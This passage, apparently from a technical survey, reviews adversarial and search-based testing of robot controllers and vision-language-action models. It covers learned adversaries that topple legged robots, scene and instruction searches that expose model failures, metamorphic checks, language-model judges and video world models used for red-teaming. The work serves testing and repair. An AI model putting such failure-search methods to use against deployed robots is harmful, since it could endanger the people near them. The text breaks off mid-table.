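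Fixed tests remain common. *ADP* (2026) measures a humanoid's recovery from pushes in four directions. *SafeMind* (2026) reports no failures in 200 trials for each of four disturbances to a four-legged robot, including a 50-newton push and a sudden loss of friction. Such tests are useful for comparing controllers, but the simple ANYmal controller would have looked just as safe on them.

For the real robot, Shi and colleagues returned to the competition controller and used only commands and orientation errors, because they could apply precise forces only in simulation. As in the simulator, the robot lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees but not with errors of up to 2 degrees, the two settings they compared. An early stop just before the fall protected the hardware. They don't report the number of trials, so the match supports the simulator but doesn't show how reliably the sequence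 makes the robot lose its balance. They didn't test the failures that involve forces on the feet on the real robot.

The method also works on controllers that aren't neural networks. In simulation, an adversary with the same ranges for commands and orientation errors toppled a Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot, running a conventional controller that plans its movements from a physical model.

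### Fine-tuning and searching again

A three-stage experiment with the simple controller shows how repairing one weakness can leave another close to it. The simulated robot walks forwards on flat ground at 0.4 m/s.

1. Shi and colleagues let the adversary push forwards, backwards and to one side, but not to the other. It learns to make the robot fall.
2. They fine-tune the controller while this adversary pushes it.
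3. They train a new adversary against the repaired controller and allow pushes to both sides. The robot falls again, mostly because of pushes from the side that the first adversary couldn't use.

Replaying the pushes from stage 1 after the repair could have given a perfect score. The box-packing robot and the plug-inserting arm were tested only that way.

Shi and colleagues created the gap in this experiment by restricting the first search. A second experiment is more worrying because the search itself missed a weakness. They trained a controller only on pushes from roughly ahead or behind, which left it vulnerable to pushes toward either side. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After fine-tuning, the robot withstood those pushes, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right. The controller resisted pushes in both directions only after a second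 round of fine-tuning.

Each adversary tends to settle on one strategy, so a single search can miss a weakness that is the mirror image of the one it finds. Different random starting weights or different rewards can lead to different strategies. By changing the reward, Shi and colleagues obtained adversaries that made ANYmal's body hit its front leg or that overloaded a knee motor.

The repair of the competition controller is better supported by evidence. New adversaries failed to topple the repaired controller in simulation or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees and with extra pushes from the operator on the real robot. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost balance.

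Even so, an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no weaknesses remain. The new adversaries used the same learning method, and none of them could disturb the controller's 208 measurements of ground height. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find every weakness. A supplier who claims to have repaired a walking controller should at least be able to say how many new adversaries failed, what they could change and how long they trained.

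Repeating the cycle of finding and repairing failures does not guarantee that it will end. Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, ran eight rounds on a simulated humanoid. In each round, coding agents wrote programs to disrupt the robot while another agent wrote a defence, and both sides used the previous round's results. The repairs fixed particular failures but did not establish lasting robustness.

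### The cost in ordinary performance

A controller that trains too much against an adversary can become overcautious. Shi and colleagues therefore exposed the competition controller to the adversary in only 5% of cases during fine-tuning, and to the usual random disturbances in the rest. They then measured what had changed in ordinary walking:

| Ground | Change in speed error (m/s) | Change in average joint torque (Nm) |
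|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.002 | +0.42 |
| Stairs | +0.008 | +0.26 |
| Scattered stones | +0.006 | −0.26 |
| Rough | −0.006 | −1.76 |

After this repair, the robot follows its commands slightly less accurately on three of the four surfaces, but the largest increase in error is under 2% of a walking speed of 0.5 m/s. These measures leave out other things an operator might care about, such as top speed or battery life.

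### Adversaries for humanoids

In *Keep on Going* (AAAI 2026), Zhang, Cao and colleagues applied the idea to the Unitree G1 humanoid, which they trained to walk over difficult ground and to imitate recorded human movements, including dances. Their adversary is penalized for every time step in which it interferes, so it learns to wait for moments when the robot is vulnerable. It rarely acts while the robot is on flat ground, but when the robot prepares to climb stairs, a few brief disturbances make the robot fall.

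In an earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), the adversary can distort the readings from the robot's body, the joint positions the controller commands, the strength of the motors and, for the walking task, the map of ground heights, which Shi and colleagues had left out. It also uses their smoothness term.

Zhang and colleagues gave random disturbances the same ranges as the adversary, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one with standard push tests. The simulated robot completed its tasks at these rates:

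| Controller trained with | Random disturbances | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The middle row matters most to a tester because a controller that copes with 94% of random tests fails every time when a trained adversary chooses from the same ranges. The 95.7% in the last row is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues alternate between training the adversary and the controller, but don't report training a fresh adversary against the finished controller. The three-stage experiment on ANYmal shows why such a test matters.

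Tests on the real robot don't have this problem, because they didn't use an adversary. The average success rate on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, with 50 trials on each, was 65% after training with random disturbances and 90% after training with the adversary. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 40% improvement, relative to the 65% rate. The largest gain was on stairs, from 47% to 84%.

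They also tried an adversary that interferes all the time. Controllers trained against it did worse in undisturbed walking than those trained with random disturbances, and the loss grew with the strength of the interference. When the penalty on interference was too heavy, the adversary hardly acted and the controller learned little from it. The small loss that Shi and colleagues measured may therefore not hold for another robot or training mix.

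### Other sources of disturbance

Most recent work uses adversaries for training, with testing as a by-product. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* trains a four-legged robot against a learned force, on the grounds that random forces ignore the robot's state and so rarely push in the most effective direction. In *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning* (2025), the disturbance comes from the robot itself. One policy moves the upper body of a full-size humanoid, another keeps the legs walking, and the two train against each other. Such disturbances are realistic because the robot's own arm movements will also unbalance it in use.

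The search can also include the ground. In simulation, an adversary for the competition controller learned to turn ANYmal towards the edge of a staircase before tipping it over. For robots that jump gaps and climb obstacles, *FCTS* (2026) uses a tree search to generate new training terrain based on where and how earlier failures happened. An average success rate would show that a course was hard but not which part caused the fall.

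Correcting the simulator can help a walking robot withstand disturbances more than adversarial training does. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) concerns a two-legged robot whose leg joints form closed loops, which simulators often simplify. Under a constant external force, the robot stayed up for an average of 4.77 seconds when its controller had trained with the simplified legs and 8.48 seconds when it had trained with the correct ones. Adding an adversary to training with the correct legs raised the average to 9.71 seconds.

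## Testing vision-language-action models

The robots in the earlier tests each had one job, such as packing boxes or walking. A vision-language-action (VLA) model can attempt many jobs because it takes the task as a written instruction. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how these models usually work. Part of the network turns a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the Pepsi can", into tokens, which are short lists of numbers. A transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, uses these tokens to predict the next movement. The output is seven numbers: three for how far the hand should move, three for how it should turn and one for the gripper. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes another picture, and the process repeats until the robot finishes the task or reaches the step limit.

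A vision-language-action (VLA) model uses one network to turn camera images and a text instruction into robot actions, so changing either input can change the robot's movement. For example, a brighter lamp can make a VLA model miss the socket when inserting a plug, though it can't affect a policy whose only inputs are positions. The search space therefore has to include the choice of objects, their layout, the lighting, the camera position and the wording of the instruction.

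### Random scenes with VLATest

VLATest generates scenes at random. It varies ten things:

- the type, position and orientation of the target object
- the number of other objects, and their types, positions and orientations
- the brightness of the light
- the position and orientation of the camera

It doesn't learn from earlier results, so it serves as a random baseline for the guided tools that came later. Wang and colleagues used it to test seven models released between 2022 and 2024. They generated 1,000 scenes for each of four tasks, with up to three extra objects per scene, normal lighting and the usual camera position.

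| Task | Success rate of the best model | Average of the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 34.4% | 12.8% |
| Move one object next to another | 12.7% | 6.0% |
| Put one object on another | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Put one object into another | 1.1% | 0.5% |

A version of Google's RT-1 was the best model at picking up objects. Its developers had reported a 92% success rate on their own tasks. The models learned from recordings of real robots, so the simulator's artificial images may explain part of the gap between that rate and the simulated results.

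Clutter made the task harder. The models picked up the target in 17.3% of scenes on average when nothing else was on the table, and in about 8% when there were four other objects. In one scene, a model picked up a Pepsi can when it stood alone, but took the 7 Up can instead when there were two other cans on the table.

To test the effect of lighting, Wang and colleagues took the 1,434 scenes that a model had passed and ran each one three more times, with the light up to 20 times brighter or dimmer. A person could still recognise the objects at both extremes. The models passed 61% of these reruns. When the camera moved slightly instead, they passed 34%.

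Some of this loss may be due to chance, because a model that passes a scene once may fail it the next time even if nothing changes. When the task was to move one object next to another, OpenVLA, the largest model, passed all 127 of its scenes again under every change of light. The four RT-1 models lost almost none of their scenes, but the two Octo models lost most of theirs. OpenVLA and RT-1 may cope well with changes of light in this task, or the light may have barely altered the images and Octo's behaviour may vary from run to run. Rerunning the scenes without any change would distinguish between these explanations.

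Wang and colleagues also measured how much of the table the target's positions covered, which was about 64% after 100 tests and all of it after 1,000. This measure is based only on the target's position, so full coverage doesn't mean the tests tried every object in every position, let alone with every combination of lighting and clutter.

### Predicting which scenes will fail

Failing scenes often lie close together in the search space. If one scene passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so a distant scene is a better choice for the next test. Adaptive random testing therefore draws a handful of random candidates, measures how far each one is from the nearest scene already tested, and runs the candidate with the largest distance.

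*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) adds a surrogate model, a random forest of 150 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no conditions to the object, its position and its orientation, and the trees together give a probability that the scene will cause a failure. After every test, the program retrains the forest on the results so far.

Kanwal and colleagues combine distance and prediction in two ways. The sorting method puts the candidates in order of distance and runs the first one that the forest expects to fail. The weighted method gives each candidate a score and runs the one with the highest:

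score = α · p + (1 − α) · d, with α = min(0.85, i/N)

Here p is the predicted probability of failure, and d is the distance to the nearest earlier test, rescaled so that the closest candidate gets 0 and the farthest gets 1. The current test is number i, and N is the search budget. Early in the search α is small, so distance has most of the weight. The weight on the prediction grows as the search continues but never exceeds 85%.

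Suppose the budget is 200 tests and there are three candidates. A red can lies close to an earlier failure, a sponge is in a less familiar place, and a spoon lies far from anything tested so far. Their raw distances are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30, which rescale to 0, 0.6 and 1. With invented probabilities, the scores at three points in the search would be:

| Candidate | p | d | Score at test 40 (α = 0.2) | Score at test 120 (α = 0.6) | Score at test 160 (α = 0.8) |
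|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.54 | **0.72** |
| Sponge | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.61 | **0.63** | 0.64 |
| Spoon | 0.20 | 1 | **0.84** | 0.52 | 0.36 |

At test 120, the sponge has the highest score, 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.63. At test 40, the program would have chosen the spoon in order to explore, and at test 160 it would choose the can because a failure is likely.

### What the predictor added

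Kanwal and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0, EO-1 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.6 on a single simulated task, picking up one of seven objects. They chose this task because the models do best at it, which makes failures harder to find. They ran each search ten times, with 200 tests per run. The table gives the median share of tests that failed.

| Model | Random | Distance only | Sorting | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
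| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% | 59.6% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.0% | 97.5% |

GR00T-N1.6 failed 35.6% of random tests and 65.3% of the tests chosen by the sorting method. Kanwal and colleagues describe this as a drop in the success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but every method tested the same model, and only the choice of tests changed.

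Selecting tests by distance alone raised the share that failed by only about one point. This is expected, because spreading tests evenly keeps them from bunching together but doesn't send more of them into the failing regions. Adaptive random testing is more useful for hitting a small failing region sooner.

The predictor nearly doubled the number of failures found in 200 tests, from about 71 to about 131. As with the box-packing robot's suction gripper, random testing would find a first failure almost at once, so the extra failures are mainly useful as training data. The predictor's success also shows that the failures depend on the scene. If GR00T-N1.6 had failed a third of the time in every scene, no predictor could have raised the share. An engineer could inspect the forest's predictions to see which objects and positions cause failures.

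A method can reach a high failure share by testing the same weakness repeatedly. On GR00T-N1.6, the sorting method found failures with about 85% of the seven objects, compared with 96% for random tests, because it sometimes missed an object that rarely failed. The weighted method reached 97%, and its failure share was only 2.5 points lower than the sorting method's. The weighted method is probably the better choice for most teams, since missing an entire object matters more than finding slightly fewer failures.

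Search-based testing is not worth the effort for OpenVLA, which failed about 95% of random tests. It did similarly poorly in VLATest, where it picked up the target in only 5.9% of scenes.

### VLAMotor and distance from the training data

FATE-VLA learns only by running the robot. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks scenes before running them, by how well the training data supports the model's behaviour in each one. This requires the training data and access to the network's internals, which the model's developer has but a customer may not.

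VLAMotor starts with a pool of random scenes from VLATest. It shows each scene to the model and reads the network's internal state just before the movement comes out. It then finds the training examples with the most similar internal states and checks what the robot did in them. For a model that picks from a fixed list of movements, the uncertainty score is

U = support for the best alternative movement ÷ support for the chosen movement

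Support is the share of nearby examples that contain the movement, with closer examples weighted more heavily. Suppose the model chooses to move left, but by weight only 30% of the examples contain a move left and 60% contain a move down. Then the score is U = 0.6/0.3 = 2, which suggests that the scene is unfamiliar to the model. VLAMotor keeps the scenes with the highest scores and removes those whose internal states are nearly identical, because they would probably expose the same weakness.

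VLAMotor ran 100 tests for each combination of four tasks and three models, and 1,108 of the 1,200 tests (92%) failed. But random tests also failed often. On the two models that VLATest also supports, 723 of VLAMotor's 800 tests failed (90%), compared with 669 of 800 random tests (84%). VLAMotor's test selection made a bigger difference to how much of the table the tests covered, raising it from 64% to 83%.

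The more original part of VLAMotor turns failures into training data. An agent running on the language model GPT-5-mini reviews a replay of a failed run, describes what went wrong and assembles a repair from a library of 16 skills. These include locating the object again, changing the gripper width, approaching from another direction and retrying the grasp. Conventional motion software carries out the steps in the simulator. If the robot now completes the task, the run becomes a training example. If it fails again, the agent gets a description of the new failure and tries again.

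Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on these examples and the original training data. The repaired models succeeded 683 times on 1,200 new scenes. Before the repair, the models had succeeded 92 times on the earlier scenes. In 80 new scenes with a real Franka arm, the original π0.5 model failed every time, and the repaired version succeeded in 46. These tests used scenes that the models had not trained on, unlike the replays used for the box-packing robot and the plug.

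The size of the improvement is uncertain because of how Liao and colleagues handled reruns. Results can vary between runs, so they did five reruns of each test that still failed, but none of the tests that passed. They don't explain how the reruns counted. If one success was enough to turn a failure into a pass, a model that succeeds in 20% of attempts would pass 74% of its scenes.

The second problem is that a model that fails 80 out of 80 ordinary tasks may just be unfamiliar with this particular robot, camera and table. If so, fine-tuning on any successful runs in the same surroundings might have helped, whether or not they came from failures. A fairer comparison would be to fine-tune another copy on the same number of successful runs from random scenes.

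### Scenes that no robot could solve

A test generator can easily produce an impossible task. If the instruction is to put an apple into a Coke can, every model fails, so the failure isn't evidence of a flaw in the model. Wang and colleagues wrote a list of such combinations by hand so that VLATest would skip them. They also keep objects at least 15 cm apart and limit the camera's movement so that the whole scene stays in view. These rules exclude the obvious cases, but they may not exclude an object that the arm can't reach at the required angle, or one lying so that the gripper can't close around it.

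Guided search makes this problem worse. An impossible scene fails every time, so a learned predictor soon rates similar scenes as likely failures, and the search runs more tests on them. This raises the share of failed tests and makes the search look more successful than it is. VLAMotor's goals also favour impossible scenes. Liao and colleagues call the 92 tests that the models passed ineffective and blame VLATest's scene generator for 58 of them, a standard by which an impossible scene would always count as effective.

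They report no check that the 1,108 failed scenes were solvable. When the task was to put one object on another, 299 of 300 tests failed, which could mean that the models are very bad at it or that many of the scenes were unreasonable. In their repair experiment, a repaired model solved 57% of the new scenes, so if these resemble the old ones, roughly 57% or more of the failed scenes were solvable. For putting one object on another, the figure is only 37%.

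The repair agent could have provided a more direct check of whether a scene was solvable. If it completes a task that the model failed, its success proves that the scene was solvable, as the scripted controller's did for the underwater robot's shifted hatch. A team could report only these scenes as confirmed failures of the model and have a person inspect the rest.

### Why lifting an object is a crude test

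A search that needs thousands of runs needs a program to judge them. In VLATest, a robot passes the pick-up task if it holds the right object at least 2 cm up for five consecutive frames. It passes even if it knocks over other objects on the way, crushes the object, or drops it just after the fifth frame.

Programs that check only the final state can also accept a correct result that the robot reached in the wrong way. Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *MANGO*, describe a robot that had to store a bottle in a cabinet. It left the bottle outside, but the door pushed the bottle in as it closed, so the check recorded a success.

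One simulator function used in the tests counted an object as lifted if it was far enough above the ground. In some scenes the tabletop was higher than that threshold, so the function wrongly counted objects resting on the table as lifted.

### Comparing two related runs

Metamorphic testing replaces the question "was this run correct?" with "do these two runs relate to each other as they should?" For example, a robot should reach for an apple in much the same way whether the instruction is to pick it or grab it. The tester doesn't need to define a good grasp. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, use five such relations:

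| Change to the test | Expected effect on the hand's path |
|---|---|
| Replace the verb with a synonym | None |
| Add an object 10 cm from the target | None |
| Change the brightness slightly | None |
| Negate the instruction ("Don't pick the apple") | A clear difference |
| Move the target | A shift of similar size |

They compare the two paths by their Fréchet distance. If a person walked along one path and a dog along the other, each at any speed but never backwards, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest leash that let both reach the end.

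Valle and colleagues took 1,864 simulated runs in which five VLA models had passed the ordinary check and repeated each run five times, once with each change, which gave 9,320 pairs. They tried three limits on how much the two paths in a pair could differ. The table shows how many of the changed runs failed the ordinary check, the path comparison, or both.

| Limit | Only the ordinary check | Only the comparison | Both |
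|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 20 cm | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 30 cm | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

The comparison revealed problems that the ordinary check can't detect, such as collisions, shaky movements and needless detours. At the 30 cm limit, an added object caused the most violations in 14 of 20 model-task combinations.

But the totals are a poor measure of how unreliable the models are. Valle and colleagues chose the limits from their own preliminary results, so that about 20%, 50% and 80% of the distances would fall below them. This almost guarantees that roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of the pairs break the relations, and the actual figures are 77%, 48% and 25%. A sounder way to set the limit is to repeat the same test without any change, measure how far apart the paths normally are, and count only larger differences as violations.

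A violation also isn't always a failure, since the robot may change its path to reach around an added object and still pick up the apple safely. The ordinary check gives clearer evidence of a problem. It recorded 4,295 failures among the changed runs. Some of these may be runs with a negated instruction, where not picking up the apple is the right result. Even if every such run is counted among the failures, a third of the other changed runs failed, and each of them started from a run that had passed.

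### Language models as judges

A person can watch a video and see whether the robot did its job, so it's natural to ask a vision-language model to do the same. Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, showed GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,032 videos of simulated robots, half of them successes and half failures. The published precision and recall imply approximately these error rates:

| Task | GPT-4.1: failures accepted | GPT-4.1: successes rejected | Gemini: failures accepted | Gemini: successes rejected |
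|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 16% | 46% | 54% | 16% |
| Move near | 5% | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| Put on | 3% | 25% | 42% | 13% |
| Put in | 2% | 26% | 18% | 35% |

GPT-4.1 judged runs more strictly than Gemini, but both sometimes accepted a run in which the robot almost finished the task, moved the wrong can or made the right movements without completing the task. Four open models did worse in a small trial and accepted every video.

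The choice of judge could change a test result as much as the choice of search algorithm. Suppose a model actually fails 36% of its pick-up tests, about the rate that random testing found for GR00T-N1.6. With the error rates above, GPT-4.1 would report a failure rate of about 60%, and Gemini about 27%. These errors would also misdirect a guided search. If GPT-4.1 tends to wrongly report failures for a particular object or camera angle, the search will keep returning to it.

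The judges' confidence doesn't help identify the errors. Gemini's verdicts had an average probability above 99.9%, whether they were right or wrong. Saurabh and colleagues suggest combining the two models, and a person could then review the videos on which they disagree. The automatic part costs about 3 cents and takes about seven seconds per video. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may well judge better, but a team should still measure the error rates on its own videos before relying on them.

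MANGO uses language models to write the check rather than to judge each run. One agent breaks the instruction into steps and assigns each step a condition that the simulator can test. Other agents look for mistakes, and a final agent accepts the check or sends it back. To pass the check for storing a bottle in a fridge, the robot must open the fridge and pick up the bottle in either order, then put the bottle inside and close the door. Because the check tests each step, it would detect that the bottle in the earlier example was never properly placed in the cabinet.

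Valle and colleagues compared these checks with the handwritten ones of two benchmarks over 2,814 runs. The comparison includes only the generated checks that the simulator could execute, which were 79% for one benchmark and 93% for the other. The verdicts agreed in 91% of runs. MANGO's checks rejected 166 runs that the handwritten ones accepted (16% of the runs accepted by the handwritten checks) and accepted 97 that the handwritten ones rejected (5.5% of the runs they rejected).

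These aren't all errors by MANGO, since the handwritten checks are sometimes wrong too, as with the bottle. After inspecting the cases, Valle and colleagues attribute 93 of the 166 false alarms to badly generated checks, which tested the wrong object or had missing details. They attribute the 97 misses to the simulator. In 48 of these, a robot put an object into a container and it bounced out again. They count that as a success, reasoning that the robot had done its part and a real object wouldn't have bounced. A tester might reasonably count it as a failure.

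The step-by-step checks also correctly identified where the run went wrong in 78% of 336 failed runs, up from 50% before Valle and colleagues corrected two simulator functions, including one that counted objects on the table as lifted. MANGO depends on exact information about every object, which is available in a simulator but not in a real workplace. A judge that works from video could in principle be used there, though Saurabh and colleagues tested theirs only on simulated videos.

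### When the same scene passes and fails

A VLA model can pass a scene on one run and fail it on the next. As the metamorphic study by Valle and colleagues explains, models such as π0 and GR00T start with random numbers and refine them into a movement, so the same image can produce slightly different movements. Simulators also add variation. When the MANGO team replayed recorded runs, small differences in how objects touched sometimes changed the outcome. If the gripper arrives a few millimetres further to the left, a can may tip over instead of sliding between the fingers.

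Each scene therefore has a probability of failure, and one run gives little information about that probability. FATE-VLA repeats the whole 200-test search ten times, but each chosen scene still gets a single run. Some of its failures are probably scenes that the model usually passes.

The number of repeats a tester needs depends on the question:

| Question | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| Can a scene fail that fails half the time? | 5 |
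| Can a scene fail that fails one time in five? | 14 |
| Can a scene fail that fails one time in twenty? | 59 |
| Does a scene fail nearly always, or about half the time? | 10 |
| What is the failure probability, to within 10 percentage points? | about 100 |
| Has a change raised the failure probability from 20% to 50%? | about 40 with the change and 40 without |

The first three rows give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, using n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the scene's failure probability. In the fourth row, the tester calls a scene a reliable failure if at least eight of ten repeats fail. A scene that fails half the time gets this label by mistake in about 5% of cases, and a scene that fails 90% of the time misses it in about 7%. The last row gives an 80% chance of detecting the change.

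It makes more sense to run each scene once during the search and then repeat only the failures ten times, because repeating every test would waste most of the budget on scenes that pass. The first failure shouldn't count towards the ten, because the tester chose the scene because of it. For GR00T-N1.6, ten repeats of 131 failures come to 1,310 runs. These would take under three hours at 7.5 seconds each, the time measured for the slightly older GR00T-N1.5. The search itself takes 25 minutes.

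Fixing the random numbers makes a failure easier to reproduce and debug, but it hides how often the failure happens. A team can save the random numbers from the failed run for debugging, then repeat the test with new ones to estimate how often it fails.

### Changing the wording of the instruction

A model that has learned "pick up the apple" may fail when told to "take the apple from the table". Wang and colleagues found that the models in their study often failed when a task was reworded. In the metamorphic tests, synonyms caused fewer violations than added objects, but they still noticeably changed some models' movements.

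Negation caused more trouble, but the path comparison is a weak test of it because it only requires the path to change. With a limit of 20 cm, a robot told "don't pick the apple" still satisfies the relation if it picks up the apple by a route 25 cm from the original. The ordinary check works better if the tester reverses it, so that the robot fails if it lifts the apple.

These studies test a fixed set of changes, but a search could also look for the wordings that cause the most failures. Kanwal and colleagues mention one such tool, DAERT, which looks for phrasings that expose a model's weaknesses with language. In such a search, a language model could generate 20 phrasings of a task, the simulator would run them all on the same scene, and the language model would write new variants of the ones that failed. Wording is easier to search than new tasks because the meaning, and therefore the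 check for success, stays the same.

An instruction can become ambiguous, just as a scene can become impossible. "Move the can next to the bottle" becomes unclear when there is a second can on the table. If the robot then moves the wrong can, the instruction is at fault. Someone has to confirm that each instruction that led to a failure still has a single sensible meaning in its scene, which is quick because only the failures need checking.

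Some of the worst results in a search over instruction wordings are probably due to chance, so the tester should rerun the worst phrases and the original instruction on the same scene before concluding that the wording caused the poor results.

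## Testing with generated images and video

Most of the searches described so far ran in physics simulators, which calculate motion from the shape, mass and friction of each object. Building a faithful scene in one is slow. Somebody has to find or make a 3D model of every object, and soft objects and people are hard to simulate. Matching the simulated images to the real camera can take months of expert work, as Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind explain in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The images need to match because a policy that works from camera images can fail when only the colour of the table changes.

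Some developers therefore replace the simulator with a generative model, which has learned how scenes look and change from large collections of pictures or videos. A tester can then add a laptop to a scene by typing a sentence. But the model's physics also comes from those pictures and videos, not from equations, and it can be wrong.

### Editing the robot's camera images

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) predict how changes in a robot's surroundings will affect its policy without running the robot. Their robot arm grasped blocks, soft toys and small cans on a table. Two results would have been hard to guess. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the arm's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made almost no difference.

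The RoboART tool starts with 100 camera images from the first moment of ordinary runs. An image-editing model, Imagen 3, changes each image according to a written instruction, such as adding a person close to the table. It makes four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.

RoboART then feeds the edited images to the policy and reads the network's internal summary of each, a long list of numbers. It measures how far this summary lies from the most similar summaries of ordinary training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly, and the prediction is

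predicted success rate = 1 − share of images that are anomalies

The threshold is set so that the formula's prediction matches the policy's actual success rate under ordinary conditions. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, 35% of ordinary images must count as anomalies. If 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light then exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%. VLAMotor similarly ranks scenes by their distance from the training data.

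Majumdar and colleagues chose twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table, four added objects, a person nearby and a different table height. They tested two policies on the real arm, with at least 20 trials per condition. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, which Majumdar and colleagues describe as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. Chance alone could produce an average error of about 10 points, but 19 is too large to be explained by chance.

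The editing may not be the main source of error. On real photographs of the changed conditions, the detector's average errors were 20 and 21 points, though there were only about 20 photographs per condition. How familiar an image is doesn't reliably predict whether a system will fail on it.

RoboART also can't predict the effect of anything the first image doesn't show, such as an increase in an object's weight. It produces a list of conditions to try first on the real robot. These aren't counterexamples, because the robot never carries out a run.

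The team used that list to decide where to collect more training data. One policy was predicted to do worst under blue light, with a blue table and at the changed table height. They recorded about an hour of demonstrations in each of these conditions and trained the policy further on a mixture of old and new data. Its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions, and two- to fivefold under other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no new data. A sevenfold rise is only possible from a starting rate of 14% or less, so the gains in percentage points may be less impressive than the multiples. As with VLAMotor's repair, the team did not compare the results with training on the same amount of data from other conditions.

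### Running a policy inside a video model

Choromanski and colleagues simulate whole runs with a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show next if the robot makes given movements. They built it from Veo 2, Google's 2024 text-to-video model, which starts with random noise and refines it into a video. They trained Veo further on robot recordings so that it also takes the current camera image and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates images in which the arms follow those poses. The views from all four cameras sit side by side in one frame, which helps keep them consistent.

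The policy, a vision-language-action model for a two-armed robot, plans its next movements. The video model generates the images that should result, and the policy plans again from those images. The run ends after eight seconds, and a person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The team compared eight versions of the policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the video model and on real robots. The video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

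They then edited the scenes to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle, and rebuilt these scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower the success rate most and soft toys least. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only four kinds of change, and four pairs of unrelated numbers reach a correlation that high about 7% of the time. The study included more than 1,600 real trials. Predicted and real success rates also correlated strongly across policies, except with unfamiliar objects, where every policy did badly.

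The videos also helped explain failures. When the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana.

For the safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, and used a language model to discard unsuitable ones. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. When the team repeated both scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe way. These findings are useful, since discovering the first failure with a real hand could injure someone. But the team doesn't report how many scenes they tried, or how many predicted hazards did not occur on the real robot. Both examples also depend mainly on where the robot moves, which a video model probably predicts better than what happens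 when objects touch.

### Automated search inside a video model

In both projects, people chose the kinds of change to test, and the result of one test did not influence the choice of the next. Majumdar and colleagues leave iterative search to future work.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) runs a real search inside a video model, but over possible outcomes instead of scenes. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from a height, the beans may or may not spill. The video model can generate either outcome from the same starting image and movements, depending on the random noise it starts from, so a single video can easily miss the spill.

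A person describes the failure in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". A vision-language model estimates from the generated video the probability that this happened. StressDream calculates how to change the noise to raise that probability, generates a new video and repeats this ten times. For the robot arm, the noise consists of 57,600 numbers, far too many for most of the search methods in the ARCH competition. StressDream can search them because the vision-language model supplies a gradient, which shows how to adjust all the numbers at once to raise the probability.

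Without a constraint, the search would soon find noise unlike anything in the video model's training, and the resulting video could show an impossible accident. StressDream therefore penalises noise that no longer looks random. One penalty applies when the noise vector's length is far from 240, because a vector of 57,600 independent standard normal numbers almost always has a length close to √57,600 = 240. In a test with a simple simulated car, where the team could calculate which failures were possible, removing the penalties produced many false failures.

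The video model reproduced 54% of the failures in recordings of 100 failed robot-arm runs, and the search raised this to 94%. Because the test included only failed runs, it doesn't measure false alarms. The search did avoid false alarms in other examples, producing no spill from a closed bag or a bag of sticky sweets. The team also used the search to give risky demonstrations less weight in training, which raised a policy's success rate from 39% to 71%.

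The method is seriously limited because each video takes several minutes to generate and the search can't produce a failure that the video model hasn't learned. For example, a video model of driving that had never trained on collisions could not generate one, even when the search was set up to find one.

Searches over the scene itself still tend to use physics simulators. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies 25 quantities, including object positions, camera position and lighting. It runs each scene four times and gives the scene no credit if all four runs fail, which steers the search away from impossible scenes.

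| Project | What varies | How the tests are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues | Edited camera images | People choose twelve conditions |
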